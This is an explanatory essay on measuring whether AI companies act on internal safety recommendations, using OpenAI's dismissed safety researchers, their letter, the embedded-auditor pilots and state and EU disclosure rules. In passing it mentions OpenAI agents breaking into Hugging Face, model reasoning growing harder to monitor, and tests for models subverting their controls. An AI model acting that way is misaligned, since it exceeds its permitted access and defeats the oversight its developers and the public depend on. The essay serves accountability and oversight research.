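Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, made a claim that would be easier to check. According to *openai exodus*, he said the company had not honored its public commitments to give a certain amount of computing power to the superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Computing records could confirm or refute this. Former employees help outsiders most when they name a promise or decision that someone else can look up.

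Employees whose advice the company follows have less reason to resign in protest, and some who leave unhappy keep quiet. OpenAI's exit paperwork once included a promise not to disparage the company, though in 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promise. After Robinson's essay appeared, some readers said that people who publish such essays should disclose how much company stock they hold or have sold. The request is fair, but a former employee who still holds a lot of stock has a financial reason to protect the company's reputation.

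Company documents and former employees have different biases, so they can give very different pictures of the same company. Suppose a company received 100 recommendations, followed 60 and refused 40. Its system cards mention 18 that it followed and two that it refused, which suggests that it followed 90 percent. Former employees describe one that it followed and six that it refused, which suggests 14 percent. Both rates are far from the true 60 percent, even though every statement is accurate. Averaging them gives 52 percent, which is closer only by chance.

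### Putting limits on a rate

Outsiders can do better by treating what they don't know as unknown. Suppose a court filing reveals that a safety committee made 20 recommendations last year. A journalist confirms that executives adopted six and rejected four, but can't find out what happened to the other ten. The lowest possible rate assumes that executives adopted none of those ten, and the highest assumes that they adopted all of them:

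lowest rate = confirmed adoptions ÷ total = 6 ÷ 20 = 30 percent

highest rate = (total − confirmed rejections) ÷ total = (20 − 4) ÷ 20 = 80 percent

The journalist can report that the company followed between 30 and 80 percent of the advice. The company followed six of the ten recommendations with confirmed outcomes, but the overall rate is 60 percent only if executives treated the other ten the same way. They may not have, since a company tends to advertise the advice it adopts.

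The true rate for these 20 recommendations must lie between 30 and 80 percent if the journalist classified the ten confirmed cases correctly. Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not allow for chance. If one of the six adoptions rests only on the company's word, the journalist should move it to the unknown group, which widens the range to between 25 and 80 percent. Each unknown case the journalist resolves narrows the range by five percentage points.

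Extra information can narrow the range further. If several former reviewers independently recall that executives adopted at least two but no more than seven of the ten missing recommendations, the range shrinks to between 40 and 65 percent. The journalist should publish both ranges, since the narrower one depends on people's memories.

The method fails when nobody outside the company knows how many recommendations the committee made. Suppose a journalist finds six adoptions and four rejections, and no court filing gives the total. If the committee made only those ten recommendations, the adoption rate is 60 percent. If it made 50, the rate could be anywhere from 12 to 92 percent, and if it made 500, anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent.

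Even a rough total narrows the possible range. If the journalist can establish that the committee made between 20 and 40 recommendations, the rate must lie between 15 and 90 percent. An investor could ask a company for the total before investing, and a regulator could ask for it in a letter, without needing to see any of the recommendations.

### A public register from one letter

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. A week later, they made three recommendations to the company in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

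OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies". OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

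The researchers give a different account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI's stated reason was the way Korbak communicated with METR. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting, later asked the IT department to remove the access, and reported accidentally opening a sensitive message within minutes of doing so. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, and reported removing sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

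Both accounts could be partly right, because employees can break a written policy while doing what their colleagues normally do. The researchers wrote that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". 爱范儿 reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, argued that the public needs to know what kind of information was involved to judge whether the dismissals were justified, though OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel details private. Neither account identifies a recommendation that OpenAI refused, so the dismissals shouldn't count as rejected advice.

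The letter's three recommendations are easier to track. This small register splits two of them so that each entry covers one action:

| Entry | Recommendation | What would count as implementing it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Keep the promise to embed outside safety auditors | Auditors work inside OpenAI and can publish their findings | Under way: OpenAI has agreements with four organizations |
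| 1b | Give auditors ongoing, employee-like access | Auditors can see internal messages and documents and talk to staff much as an employee could, with no fixed end date | Promised but not implemented |
| 2 | Don't make frontier models harder to monitor | Each new model does at least as well as the last on a fixed test, or OpenAI holds it back | Unknown |
| 3a | Publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company | A clear public statement | Not demonstrated: OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking out, which is a narrower statement |
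| 3b | Set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations | Written rules that cover all such contacts | Partial: OpenAI has published protocols for embedded assessors |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR plans to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but so far it hasn't.

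The auditors have much less access than OpenAI promised. On 12 September, Sam Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access it negotiated "is not comparable" to that. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance.

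OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but the terms as described by Transluce, which has no obvious grievance, support the same conclusion about access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, a different set of commitments, and did not mention Altman's promise.

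Entry 1b should stay open because OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. A 180-day window starting on 8 October would close on 6 April. If OpenAI grants full access by then, the entry would count as implemented, but that would be little evidence of the letter's influence, because Altman made the promise almost four weeks before the letter, and Mowshowitz describes the promise as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic.

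The second recommendation is the hardest for outsiders to check. It mainly concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, which researchers read for signs of bad intentions. Korbak had investigated why this reasoning had become harder for staff to monitor in Astra-class models, so the decline began before the letter. To tell whether OpenAI is now following the advice, outsiders would need results from the same test on successive models and would need to know which design changes OpenAI considered. Apollo plans to examine whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which may partly answer the question.

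On entry 3b, Apollo's terms do clarify one kind of contact. If an employee approaches the assessors without advance approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The letter asked for clear rules, and this is one, though it is presumably more restrictive than the letter was meant to secure.

Transluce may soon provide better data than the letter does. It has promised to publish what further access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but if Transluce publishes the full list of requests, outsiders can calculate an exact approval rate.

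### What the law makes visible

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have rules for the largest AI developers. None of these rules appears to require a company to disclose the internal safety advice it rejected.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could be penalized for claiming that its advisers had all approved a dangerous launch when some had objected. The company can usually avoid this by not mentioning its advisers. The law's internal reporting channel brings some employees' concerns to the directors, but not to the public.

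Under the framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53, the company may conduct a retrospective "if needed" after a safety incident to record lessons and deal with "open action items". A list of those items, with their dates, would show whether OpenAI had finished the repairs its investigators recommended. The framework's section on incidents describes reporting to the authorities but doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the list.

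New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An incident report might lead an investigator to a warning that executives ignored, but only after something has gone wrong.

Outsiders could learn more from audits under Illinois's SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might well come across rejected recommendations. But if the auditor's job is to check whether a company follows its own rules, those rejections may not count as findings. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows leadership to reject the Safety Advisory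 Group's advice, so an auditor could report full compliance with the framework even if leadership had rejected every recommendation that year.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to giving outsiders evidence of whether internal safety recommendations change company decisions. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must justify the decision to accept the remaining risk and describe how the company reached that decision, including whether outsiders' views informed it. A candid company would mention internal objections there, but the code doesn't require companies to list them. The public sees less than the AI Office. OpenAI, for example, describes its published framework as a "publicly available summary" of the document it keeps under the code.

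By contrast, the GAO-IG Act of 2019 requires US federal agencies to list the GAO recommendations they rejected and justify each rejection. A legislature that wanted the same from AI companies could start with a smaller requirement, such as having the auditors in Illinois count the recommendations and the responses to them.

### A table a lab could publish

A company could also publish the counts voluntarily. Here is how the company with 60 recommendations from the section on uptake rates might do it:

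| Severity | Issued, January to June | Implemented and verified within 180 days | Of these, in place by the decision | Partly implemented | Rejected | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| High | 18 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Moderate | 30 | 21 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 36 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Below the table, the company should state who checked the figures, how it defines each severity rating, how many launches the advice covered and how many entries it left out. It wouldn't name any model, weakness or employee.

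The table would also make other sources more useful. If a former employee claimed that executives had rejected five critical recommendations in that period, readers could compare that claim with the three rejections the company had reported. A journalist could then ask whether the company had classified the other two as open.

Publishing this table would pose little security risk, though security is the first objection a company is likely to raise. A thief would learn that the company had rejected three critical recommendations, but not whether they concerned stolen weights or a chatbot for teenagers. The figures would also be at least six months old. A company with only one launch in the period might reveal more, because readers could guess which model the recommendations were about, but it could publish once a year instead.

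A count can't prove that the company foresaw a particular harm, though lawyers may worry that the table would alert people who want to sue.

Unfair comparisons are a more serious problem. Suppose a rival reports no critical recommendations because its reviewers are afraid to write any. Investors might conclude that the rival is safer, and journalists would almost certainly report that it is. Publishing the number of reviewers and launches would help careful readers, but others would still rank the companies. The figures are more reliable for comparing a company with its own past, as long as its counting rules and its reviewers' freedom to object stay the same.

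Publication could also damage the register. An executive who knows the public will see how many critical recommendations were rejected has a reason to press reviewers to rate a problem "high" rather than "critical". Letting only a recommendation's author set its rating reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A cautious company might share the table with only its board and an outside firm for a year before publishing it, to see whether the ratings fall.

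A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop after a bad half-year, so it should announce the publication dates in advance so that outsiders will notice if a table is missing. OpenAI has already published some unflattering information in a standard form. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior by the company's models over the previous six months. Executives may be less willing to publish a record of their own decisions than reports on what models did.

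The table is probably worth these risks for a company whose reviewers can already object freely, because outsiders currently have almost no way to check the company's claims that it listens to its reviewers. A company that isn't ready to publish the whole table could start with the total number of recommendations. A journalist who had confirmed a few adoptions and rejections could then at least calculate a range for the share that were adopted.
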